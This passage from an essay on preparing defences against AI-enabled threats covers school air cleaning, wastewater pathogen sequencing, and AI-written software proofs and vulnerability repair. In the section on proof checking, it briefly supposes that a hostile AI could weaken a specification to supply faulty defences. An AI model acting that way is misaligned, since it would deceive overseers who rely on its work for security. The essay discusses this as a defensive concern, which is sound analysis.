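Chalkbeat reports that by early 2022, Louisiana districts had budgeted $274 million for building repairs and air quality but had spent less than $6 million of it, or about 2%. Districts pay for much of the work after contractors have done it, so progress was probably ahead of spending on some projects, but most were still at an early stage two years into the pandemic.

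Designing new HVAC systems can take a school district a year before construction starts. The Evergreen district in Kalispell, Montana, has about 700 pupils and a regular annual budget of just over $5 million. It spent a year planning systems that would cost several million dollars, and asked for bids only in February 2022. K-12 Dive reports that the district's superintendent then worried that no acceptable bids would come in, that equipment would arrive late, or that builders would be short of staff. The district would have to return any money it hadn't spent by the deadline.

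States also had to approve districts' plans. New York's education officials wanted construction proposals by October 2023, and districts had to commit the money by September 2024. That left about a year to get a proposal approved and sign a contract.

Districts that reached the building stage were ordering the same equipment as many others. Deliveries for HVAC, window, door and roof projects ran 10 to 15 months late, according to an official of the Association of School Business Officials quoted by K-12 Dive. Small and rural districts struggled most to find contractors, and some received no bids. Prices also rose. Dearborn, which used relief money for the air conditioning its voters had declined to fund, had to add $12 million to a $52 million budget.

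The school calendar made these delays worse. Builders prefer to work in summer, when classrooms are empty, so a part that arrives in September can delay a project until the following June. Warden, a district in Washington state, started replacing its HVAC system and chiller in February 2022 and expected to finish that August. Neither job was complete in early April 2023, because the contractor was short of equipment and staff. Dearborn avoided some of the wait by moving one class at a time to another room while workers installed ducts.

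In an emergency, a government could waive approvals and let builders work during term, but it couldn't quickly train more electricians or manufacture more chillers. It could prepare the designs beforehand. The school district in Zuni, New Mexico, finished replacing the HVAC system at one school in autumn 2022 because it had planned the upgrade before the pandemic. Work on a chiller for its high school, under a contract signed in January 2022, was only 85% complete in spring 2023 as contractors waited for parts. Designing refits in advance costs far less than building them, and on Evergreen's timetable it would save a year.

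Because the money was temporary, districts liked to spend it on construction, which, unlike a new teacher's salary, doesn't have to be paid for every year after the grant ends. But a building project also needs more time than an emergency grant usually allows. More than 30 organisations asked the Department of Education to extend the spending deadline to December 2026. The department offered some extra time, but its guidance on the largest grant was so vague that the business officials' association told districts to plan without an extension, even if they had to cancel projects.

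### Purifiers that need no builders

The CDC recommended quicker fixes such as portable air filters, which staff can unpack and plug in. By November 2020, New York City had bought 30,000 and delivered half of them, while teachers were raising money online to buy their own (Chalkbeat, *Seeking safer classrooms, NYC teachers are crowdfunding for air purifiers*, 2020). By the next summer, the city had delivered 100,000 and was promising two for each of its 56,000 classrooms by September (Chalkbeat, *All classrooms to have 2 air purifiers next year*).

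Buying quickly meant accepting somewhat lower quality. The city chose the Intellipure Compact, which doesn't use a HEPA filter. When an engineering professor's team tested a dozen purifiers, it ranked ninth for the amount of clean air supplied. Chalkbeat's *NYC schools will put 2 air purifiers in each classroom* gives its retail price as $549 and quotes another specialist, Richard Corsi, who said that good HEPA machines at about $250 supplied twice as much clean air. In the 200 cubic metre classroom described earlier, two of the city's purifiers would cut each person's risk of infection from 7.2% to about 3.5%, while two of the cheaper machines would cut it to about 2.3%.

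The distributor, Delos, disputed the test and said airflow wasn't the only thing that mattered. WNYC's *The inside story of how NYC schools spent $90 million* (2022) reports that the city bought the purifiers after the mayor had suspended normal procurement procedures, and that Delos paid $375,000 to a firm that lobbied senior officials. If governments tested purifiers and agreed prices before an emergency, they could buy quickly without relying on suppliers' claims about what works.

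The Australian state of Victoria moved faster. In September 2021, the Victorian Government's *Following The Three Vs For A Safe Return To School* (2021) announced 51,000 air purifiers for staff rooms, sick bays, music rooms and other high-risk areas. Samsung chartered a flight from its manufacturing hub in Korea, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Vic to use air purifiers as part of safe return-to-school plan* (2021). All 51,000 reached schools before the school year began in early 2022, and in March the government ordered 60,000 more to cover every classroom by winter. The devices in the first order cost A$125 million, or about A$2,450 each, according to KED Global's *Samsung to install 51,000 air purifiers to help Australians return to school*.

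New York City's air-conditioning programme shows how construction can slow school upgrades. Air conditioning doesn't do the same job as a purifier, but installing it required the city to upgrade old electrical systems, as a ventilation refit might. Chalkbeat reports that the city equipped about 19,000 rooms from 2017 to 2022. At that pace, equipping all 56,000 classrooms would take about 15 years.

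| Programme | Equipment | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, first order | Portable purifiers | 51,000 units | About 4 months from announcement |
| New York City | Portable purifiers | 100,000 units | About a year |
| Warden, Washington | New HVAC system and chiller | One district | More than 14 months, against 6 planned |
| White Plains, New York | HVAC upgrades and other renovation | One district | 2 years planned |
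| New York City | Air conditioning and wiring | 19,000 rooms | About 5 years |

The five years assumed for a refit in earlier examples is therefore longer than portable purifiers need and perhaps shorter than ducts and wiring need. This difference also changes when work would have to start. If open-weight models reach a dangerous capability four months after frontier models do, a programme as quick as Victoria's first order could begin without a forecast, once frontier models had the capability, and just finish in time. But Victoria announced its order about 18 months into the pandemic. If a government took that long to decide, the total lag would be 22 months, with only four spent carrying out the programme.

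Victoria's order was also small. The United States has about 2.5 million classrooms, so one purifier for each would take about 50 times as many as Victoria ordered. Manufacturers could hardly have filled such an order in four months, especially if other countries wanted purifiers too. The cost would have been manageable, since two $250 purifiers for every classroom would total about $1.25 billion, less than 1% of the federal relief. Yet in early 2022, 58% of schools told Pampati and colleagues that they weren't using portable HEPA cleaners in classrooms. A lack of money can't fully explain this. Schools also needed someone to tell them which machine to buy and how many, and they had other urgent uses for the money and their staff's time.

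### Stockpiles or everyday use

One way to avoid a shortage is to store purifiers and lamps before a pandemic. A stockpile is available immediately, and its owner can test the equipment before it is needed. But once a government has filled its warehouse, it stops ordering, and factories close their production lines or never build them. Few electricians learn to install the lamps. Manufacturers don't learn from customers that a machine is too loud or a filter too hard to change, and teachers first use the equipment during a crisis. In New York, one teacher left his purifier unused for the rest of the school year and relied on his windows, according to Columbia News Service.

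The alternative is to use the equipment every day. If perhaps 10% of rooms already had air cleaning, those rooms would have some protection from the first day of a crisis. There would also be working factories, experienced installers and people used to the machines.

The argument is stronger for installers and familiarity than for factories. Suppose 10% of rooms have a purifier and each purifier lasts five years. Factories then need to supply only 2% of rooms each year. To equip the other 90% within a year, they would have to produce 45 times as much. Starting from a small industry is still much better than starting from nothing, and factories that also supply homes would have more capacity. But a stockpile would have to cover the first months while production grew, so a government would do best to have both an existing industry and a stockpile.

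South Korea is the closest example of everyday use, although it installed purifiers because of air pollution. In March 2019 its parliament passed a law requiring a purifier in every classroom, according to BreatheLife's *South Korea passes emergency measures to tackle air pollution* (2019). Purifiers were already common by then. Kim's *Gov't to Install Air-purifying Systems At More Schools Earlier* reports that 79.8% of kindergarten, elementary and special-education classrooms had them before the government sped up the programme. Gyeonggi province equipped 68,975 classrooms in a programme that began in 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Office of Education to Install 'Air Purifiers' in All Schools*. Korea's large home market may be one reason Samsung could supply Victoria so quickly.

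People can see smog, and they notice when a machine removes it. Far-UVC lamps inactivate microbes but don't remove dust or smoke, so they produce no such visible improvement. *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* adds that a business can rarely tell whether its lamps prevented any illness, and that it pays for them while the benefit is spread widely. Purifiers that also remove wildfire smoke and pollen are therefore easier to sell in ordinary times, even if lamps would do more against an engineered virus.

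### Upkeep after the emergency

Victoria gave each school six replacement filters per air purifier, enough for about two years, and made schools responsible for maintenance. The programme was due to run only until the end of 2025, but the education department still encouraged schools to use the purifiers in winter and in poorly ventilated rooms (Victorian Department of Education, 2021).

Some schools may have given up sooner. In the debate recorded in the Parliament of Victoria's *Department of Education air purifier program* (2025), David Limbrick, a critic of the programme, said he understood that new filters cost upwards of A$250 a year for some machines and that some schools had decided not to pay. He had no figures for how many, and was asking the government to release its records of the purifiers' faults, use and effects on health. If filters cost A$250 a year for each of the 107,000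 purifiers delivered, the total would be about A$27 million a year. That is a modest sum for a state government, but a head teacher could easily cut a school's share of it because few people would notice a clogged filter in a year without a pandemic.

It is also unclear whether New York's schools still use their air purifiers. In June 2025, Chalkbeat asked readers whether their schools did, in *NYC bought air purifiers for every classroom during COVID* (2025). Installed equipment also needs money for replacements. At one Brooklyn school, some of the air conditioners that parents had helped to buy had broken, and officials said they couldn't afford new ones, according to Chalkbeat's *Officials promised all NYC classrooms would get air conditioning* (2025). Nearly one in five of the city's classrooms still had no air conditioning almost three years after officials had said every classroom had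 it.

Some Korean authorities pay for upkeep directly. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Office of Education to Create Fine Dust Safe Schools* reports that the city's education office planned to cover maintenance for 4,492 air purifiers and rental fees for another 7,320. Schools there don't have to cut spending on things like textbooks to buy filters, and they have a reason to run the purifiers whenever the outdoor air is bad.

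The relief programme gave American schools no such lasting arrangement. Districts had to commit the last and largest round of pandemic relief by September 2024 and spend it by January 2025 unless they obtained an extension. Replacing filters therefore now depends mostly on state and local budgets, which had left a third of schools needing HVAC work before the pandemic.

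## Detecting a new pathogen early

A school with clogged filters and unplugged purifiers could replace the filters and plug in the purifiers within days if it knew a dangerous outbreak had begun. Factories could start making masks and tests. How much this would achieve depends on how many people are already infected when the warning comes.

Doctors have given the warning for most new diseases. *Strategies for effective pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance* describes how clinicians have discovered new pathogens by noticing unusual clusters of cases, and points out that this can miss a pathogen that spreads without symptoms at first. HIV had been spreading for decades when American doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981. The quiet-spreading biological weapons in *AI 2027* would be hard to detect for the same reason. Ordinary viruses also infect many people without causing symptoms. HMRI's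 *Could at-home nasal swabs help spot the next virus outbreak or pandemic* reports that in an Australian pilot study, where volunteers regularly swabbed their own noses, many of the infections were in people with no symptoms.

### Targeted tests and metagenomic sequencing

PCR tests are cheap, and they are sensitive because they copy one known stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Yale-New Haven Hospital had no routine test that could detect the new virus, and hundreds of swabs from its patients had tested negative for the usual ones. The Microbiologist reports that researchers then screened the swabs for a protein the body makes against viruses and found four undiagnosed cases of COVID-19.

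PCR can also miss a familiar virus that has changed. In February 2026, wastewater tests in Wisconsin detected one measles case before anyone had reported it but missed another. The virus in the missed case belonged to a genotype that caused about 5 to 10% of American measles cases in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026). Public health officials later released a modified procedure that detects this genotype better.

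Metagenomic sequencing does not require choosing a target, but nearly everything it reads is irrelevant. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combines sequencing data from four wastewater studies with estimates of local infections. It estimates that when 1% of the population catches SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus accounts for between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the fragments sequenced, known as reads.

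Hybridization capture is a compromise that uses molecular baits to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* (Child, Airey and colleagues, 2023), a British study, found that untargeted sequencing of wastewater was not sensitive enough to track how human viruses evolve, while capture worked for a range of respiratory viruses at once. But Grimm and colleagues warn that the baits may reduce sensitivity to unexpected viruses, and detecting those is the main reason to use metagenomics.

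### From sample to alarm

The largest public experiment is CASPER, a network of American laboratories that sequence wastewater. One of its leading members is SecureBio, a non-profit whose detection team was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which are spread across nine states and together serve 13 million people. The laboratories sequenced about a billion read pairs from each sample.

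Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags a small fraction for a person to examine. As the network grew, reviewers risked getting more flagged reads than they could handle. SecureBio (2026) now gives the flagged reads to frontier AI models, along with a search tool and written criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%.

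The remaining flags need confirmation. In November 2025, SecureBio's team found mumps at a site downstream from an international airport. The virus didn't match the circulating strains, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. For a new virus, laboratories would also need to develop a PCR test, because sequencing is too slow and expensive for finding out who is infected. SecureBio considers PCR the best way to expand the search for one specific target, and is discussing how to get a validated test ready sooner.

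Health officials then have to decide whether to act, and they will stop paying attention if false alarms are common. A network that took weekly samples at 1,300 sites would process 67,600 a year, so one false alarm per thousand samples would mean more than one a week. But setting the alert threshold too high can delay the response to a real outbreak. The Truthout opinion article *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) complains that the CDC raised its threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity in wastewater by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. The CDC has given technical reasons, but a local rule that requires hospitals to bring back masks when activity is "high" would now take effect later.

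CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days. A laboratory collected a sample on 9 March 2026, and on 16 March a member of the network told local health officials that it contained measles. SecureBio sees a way to reduce the time to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment.

### The share of people infected first

Grimm and colleagues also estimated the cost of detecting a virus before a given share of the population had caught it. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had accumulated. The ranges in this table come from differences between the wastewater studies, and each figure is for one site for one year.

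| Virus and method | Detection by the time 1% have been infected | Detection by the time 0.01% have been infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and reaches the sewers in large amounts. Influenza was so rare in the untargeted data that Grimm and colleagues could only set an upper limit on how common it was. Wastewater is therefore least reliable for respiratory viruses, the group most able to cause a fast pandemic. The cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 varies enormously between sites, partly because rain dilutes the virus and long pipes give it time to decay, and partly because laboratories prepared their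 samples differently. Better methods might bring costs at the expensive sites closer to those at the cheap ones.

The two more sensitive studies imply that CASPER, at its depth of a billion read pairs a week, would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after about 0.4% or 1.7% of people had been infected. If reviewers could recognise the virus from ten reads instead of 100, those shares would fall to 0.04% and 0.17%. *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* (Kaufman, 2024) estimates 0.2%, which is within this range. A fair guess is that the existing system would detect a new virus after somewhere between one person in 2,500 and one in 60 had been infected, though this depends heavily on the virus.

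CASPER's measles results look far better. Its first detection of wild measles came from a single case in an area with more than a million people, and by March 2026 it had found measles 21 times. But measles is already in the databases, so reviewers can recognise it from very little material. SecureBio also notes that nobody has yet counted the cases the network missed.

Nasal swabs are better suited to respiratory viruses because an infected person's nose contains much more of the virus, relative to everything else, than a city's sewage does. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* (2024) projected that swabs would be about twice as sensitive as wastewater to a virus like SARS-CoV-2. Their weakness is that somebody has to collect them. If a share p of people carry the virus and staff collect n swabs, the chance of including at least one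 infected person is

1 − (1 − p)^n

SecureBio's samplers collected roughly 12,000 swabs in Boston in the cold season up to March 2026, about 500 a week. If one person in 1,000 carried a new virus, a week's swabs would have a 39% chance of including the virus.

Testing at airports can give earlier warning of a disease that starts abroad. The CDC's traveller programme already collects swabs and aircraft wastewater from thousands of international passengers. In a joint test with the CDC and the biotechnology company Ginkgo, SecureBio found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage. IFP, an American think tank, proposes sequencing swabs from 20 airports and estimates that this would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers. By the formula above, a 90% chance of catching at least one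 infected traveller at that infection rate would take about 15,000 swabs, or 750 per airport. That seems feasible, though IFP's estimate rests on simulations.

### What earlier detection gains

Suppose infections double every three days. A system that detects a virus when one person in 10,000 has been infected, instead of one in 1,000, gains

log2(10) = about 3.3 doublings

or ten days. The outbreak keeps growing while the laboratory works, however. With weekly sampling, the virus becomes detectable on average three and a half days before the next sample, and a seven-day turnaround brings the delay to ten and a half days. In a city of a million people, the number infected by the time officials hear about it would be as follows.

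| Infected when the virus becomes detectable | Weekly samples, seven-day turnaround | Daily samples, three-day turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one in 1,000) | about 11,300 | about 2,200 |
| 100 (one in 10,000) | about 1,130 | about 220 |

The slow, sensitive system raises its alarm when slightly more than one person in 1,000 has been infected, so the delays use up all ten days. It still raises the alarm ten days before an equally slow system with a tenth of the sensitivity. Faster work would gain seven days at either level of sensitivity and may be cheaper than increasing sensitivity. Grimm and colleagues' lowest figures for untargeted sequencing imply that improving sensitivity from 1% to 0.01% would gain about 20 days for an extra $1.8 million a year at each site.

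Cleaner air makes sensitive detection more valuable. If every public building had excellent air cleaning and R fell from 3 to 1.43, as in the earlier example, infections would double about every ten days. Detecting the virus at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 would then give about a month more warning, and a week's delay in the laboratory would do much less harm.

### From alarm to action

An alarm lowers R only if people act on it. Buterin's estimate that prompt knowledge of infection cuts transmission threefold depends on people being able to test themselves and then stay away from others. If officials have measures that bring R below 1, starting them ten days earlier leaves about a tenth as many people infected. If their measures only slow the outbreak, starting earlier reduces the number infected at any given date, but infections keep rising. If they have no masks, tests, clean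 air or treatments to offer, and nobody stays at home, the warning doesn't change the course of the epidemic.

COVID-19 showed how long people can take to act on a clear signal. Wuhan's health authority reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January. Doctors had raised the alarm without a sequencing network. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States on 19 March, almost ten weeks after the genome was published. Tests weren't readily available in New York State until weeks after its first cases. With delays this long, ten more days of warning would have made little difference unless governments had also changed how they responded.

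A silent pathogen would make the decision even harder. In January 2020 officials could see that people in Wuhan were dying, but sewage monitoring might detect a virus that had not visibly hurt anyone. Closing schools on that evidence would be politically very difficult. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes the gap between detecting a signal and acting on it as a challenge for every metagenomic surveillance system now in development or use, and its MetaBridge project aims to address it.

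Early warnings work well when officials already know what to do. In August 2025, wastewater in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Health workers traced 225 contacts of those two patients and found five more cases, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* (2026). In Oregon, researchers tested stored sewage after a 30-case outbreak and found measles in samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases. Officials took 15 weeks to stop that outbreak after learning of it, so a warning ten weeks earlier could have helped a lot. Unlike measles, a new pathogen would have no vaccine or well-rehearsed response.

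### Coverage, money and time

The CDC's wastewater programme covers far more people than CASPER. In January 2026 it included more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people, on a budget of about $125 million a year. But IFP reports that the CDC funds only targeted tests in its sample programmes. In 2025, rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* found that no American government programme used metagenomic sequencing at scale.

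The Trump administration proposed cutting the wastewater budget to about $25 million. The Independent reported that Congress had begun to resist health cuts in general, and that most state programmes depended entirely on federal money. In February the administration also moved to take back about $600 million in public health grants from California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota. HealthDay's *Trump Pulls $600M in Public Health Funds From Four States* (2026) says that states had used such grants to hire staff, update data systems and respond to outbreaks, so these cuts would weaken both the detection of pathogens and the response to them. The wastewater programme survived in some form, since Truthout's comparison uses its data for the week ending 21 November 2026.

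The same administration's 2026 budget also proposed a new Biothreat Radar Detection System at the CDC. IFP wants the system to centre on metagenomic sequencing, at a cost of up to $100 million a year, the same amount the administration proposed to cut from wastewater monitoring. IFP would spend $44 million on airport swabs, $10 million on wastewater from aircraft at six airports, and $26 million on sequencing patients' samples that had tested negative for known viruses. In May 2026 the Center for Health Security still described Biothreat Radar as a budget request. It also listed mSCAPE, a programme led by the UK Health Security Agency, among the promising developments. mSCAPE uses sequencing data from hospital patients, so it would probably detect a severe new illness sooner than one that spread silently.

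Philanthropy currently pays for most of the untargeted monitoring in the United States. The Nucleic Acid Observatory names Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and *Nucleic Acid Observatory Updates, April 2025* (2025) reports a grant that included $3.03 million for three large sequencing runs a week and $50,000 for a rapid response if the team found something seriously concerning. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* suggests that governments have held back partly because officials lack clear evidence of how much detection they would get for their money. Most of the available estimates come from people building the systems.

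Sequencing can expand quickly with funding. CASPER's two main laboratories doubled their output between the first and second quarters of 2025, to 487 billion read pairs, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). By February 2026, Lungfish (2026), a partner laboratory, reported weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states. The CDC's sites and airports already collect samples, so a government could have many of those samples sequenced without building anything at the sites. Adding a few dozen sites, with results in about a week, therefore looks achievable within months.

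IFP expects a national system that returns sequencing results in one or two days to take two to three years to build. If open-weight models gain dangerous capabilities four months after frontier models do, work would have to begin 20 to 32 months before frontier models gain them. The smaller expansion could start with little or no forecast. Officials could also use those months to agree on how to respond to a confirmed alarm, including who would order the masks and where the first tests would go.

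## Hardening software and infrastructure

The laboratories that sequence sewage, the officials who receive their alarms, and the power stations that supply both all depend on computers. Buterin hopes developers will use AI to find flaws before release. In *My response to AI 2027*, he goes further and claims that the "endgame" of computer security strongly favours defenders. If good AI tools are openly available, he expects developers to check every change for flaws automatically.

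Buterin concedes that attackers would do well for a while if they alone had a superintelligent bug finder. He also expects some flaws to survive, because people find it hard to say exactly what they want a program to do, and because companies will use AI to write more code instead of safer code where security isn't critical. He thinks neither problem applies to stopping an attacker from taking over "the thing keeping us alive". That seems too optimistic about hospitals, where the rules on who may change a patient's dose matter a great deal and are easy to state badly.

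The larger gap in his argument is that it covers only new software. If every program released from tomorrow were flawless, most phones and browsers would be safe within weeks because they update themselves. But a factory whose controllers can't take updates and last 20 years would have replaced only 15% of them after three years.

### Safer languages and isolation

Many serious software flaws are memory errors. In C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what ends up in that memory can sometimes take over the program. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Java and Python check each access while the program runs, and Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks its rules for using memory.

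Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, but withholds most details of each flaw until its disclosure window closes. About two-thirds of the flaws with public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, are memory errors. Rewriting the software in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not remove the other third. One of these other flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and let an attacker forge the certificate that shows a bank's website is genuine. Programmers can forget to check a certificate properly in any language. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protection, and the dashboard lists a memory error in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust.

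Rewriting a large program used to take years. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, ported 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 50,000 lines a day. Nobody can read code that fast, so developers have to rely on tests to catch mistakes in such a port. The port would also carry over any faults in the original program's logic.

Isolation limits what an intruder can do after getting in. A phone runs each app in its own compartment, so a flaw in a game shouldn't expose the banking app. The compartments depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can access. An error in the kernel can break the isolation between all of them, so the kernel is one of the best places to use formal verification.

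### The cost of a proof

seL4 is a small kernel whose developers wrote a precise specification of its behaviour and then proved that the C code follows it. The proof works by matching steps. Whenever the code can move from state s to state s′, the specification must allow a move between the corresponding states, σ and σ′. If this holds for every possible step, the code can't do anything the specification forbids. The developers then proved that the specification stops one program from changing another's data without permission. A program called Isabelle checked the reasoning.

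Klein (2009) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. Nine person-years went into research and reusable tools, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 lines as verified because the proof left out the start-up code. The proof is 200,000 lines long.

Klein expected that proving a similar kernel correct would take only 6 person-years the next time. Even at that rate, proving a program the size of Sumner's port would take about 370 person-years. But the seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, although it has found small ones in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

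AI has become much better at writing such proofs. GPT-4 proved 27% of a selection of seL4's theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough for companies to run themselves. It proved 52% of 660 theorems, with the help of definitions and intermediate results that people had already worked out. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a success rate of up to 77.6%. These tests used different selections of theorems, so they don't show a precise rate of progress.

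The price per proof is low. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), each condition that a program had to satisfy cost an average of $0.48 to $1.20 in AI fees, depending on the benchmark. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts seL4 at about 70,000 proof goals. At the same price, all of them would cost

70,000 × $0.48 to $1.20 = about $34,000 to $84,000

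The 11 person-years spent on seL4 would cost $2.2 million at $200,000 per person-year. The real saving would be smaller, because seL4's goals may be harder and someone must still work out what to prove. In the larger of the proof's two stages, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* reports that AI fees are still prohibitively high, especially for industrial programs much larger than seL4. But fees are falling, and *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presents a method that costs up to 30.9% less than its strongest rival. Developers may not need specialised tools, because *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex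 do better than purpose-built proof systems.

People can use AI-written proofs without trusting the AI, because a small, separate program checks each proof and rejects false ones, whoever wrote them. This partly addresses the worry that a hostile AI would supply faulty defences. Such an AI could still weaken the specification, so people would have to read that themselves. seL4's specification is about a third as long as its C code, so this is manageable.

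### What a proof doesn't cover

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification lets every nurse change every patient's dose, a verified program will let them do it.

Klein and his colleagues' 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly. The project has since extended the proof to the machine instructions for some configurations, but it still assumes that the hardware behaves as expected. A program may also learn secrets from how long another one takes to run. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on protecting against this.

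In an abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, Anjana Rajan warns that a system can be unpredictable even when each verified component behaves exactly as proved. For example, a water company could install a verified kernel but still give its billing program permission to open the valves.

Attackers can also trick people, and perfect code wouldn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which about one in five incidents, leaving out errors and misuse by insiders, began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, so most began some other way.

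### How much AI has sped up repair

The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

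Planted flaws are an easier test in some ways, because a patch only has to satisfy the contest's scoring. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams later had to accept a wider range of inputs and produce reports that people could read. By March 2026 they had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 over two weeks. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations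 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The same skill helps attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, simulates multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release details. If he is right about the other models, defenders have less of a head start than Anthropic suggests, because attackers may already have access to equally good tools.

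Vulnerabilities in open-source software have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the dashboard gives the figures for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
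| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. This is an improvement on the spring, when the security company Tuskira counted 25 reports and 1.5 fixes a day. But the backlog has tripled. It includes some false alarms, because Anthropic now sends many reports without human review.

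VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, with only 15 added since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. The higher number is therefore a better measure of how much has been repaired. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a reason to criticize sharply.

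Both counts exclude flaws that companies fix in their own products. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. These customers were paying staff to fix their own code, whereas open-source maintainers often have to review strangers' reports in their spare time.

The quality of the reports also varies. Penetration testers, who attack systems to test them, examined 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's free scanner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 96 were genuine, though 11 of these were duplicates. An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said the company's reports were as good as human reports and sometimes better. But the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not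 describe security flaws. Six more were minor and nine were still awaiting assessment. Even after a tester confirms that a bug exists, the maintainers are the ones who know whether an attacker could reach it in normal use.

### From discovery to installation

If an AI model finds a serious flaw in an open-source library, a security firm might reproduce it and write a report, and the maintainers would prepare a fix. Other developers would then put the repaired library into their own products, and each organisation would test the new version before installing it.

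Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) gives Tuskira's figures for several of these steps. The two-week average for writing a fix comes from Anthropic.

| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Maintainers | About 5 hours |
| Write and release a fix | Maintainers | 2 weeks for serious flaws |
| Put the fix into other products | Distributors and manufacturers | Varies; one flaw can affect 18 or more packages |
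| Test the fix | The organisation using it | 2 to 6 weeks for ordinary components |
| Whole path, from report to installation | Everyone above | 3 to 5 months |

The two-week average presumably covers only fixed flaws, so we can infer little from it about the thousands still waiting. Tuskira's three to five months is also an estimate rather than a measurement of when machines received updates. It applies to ordinary business software, and the company expects testing to take longer for embedded, cryptographic and regulated components.

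Attackers may know about the flaw for much of this time. They can often work out what a program's developers repaired by comparing the old and new versions, and AI makes that quicker. A published fix therefore protects those who install it promptly but can increase the danger for everyone else.

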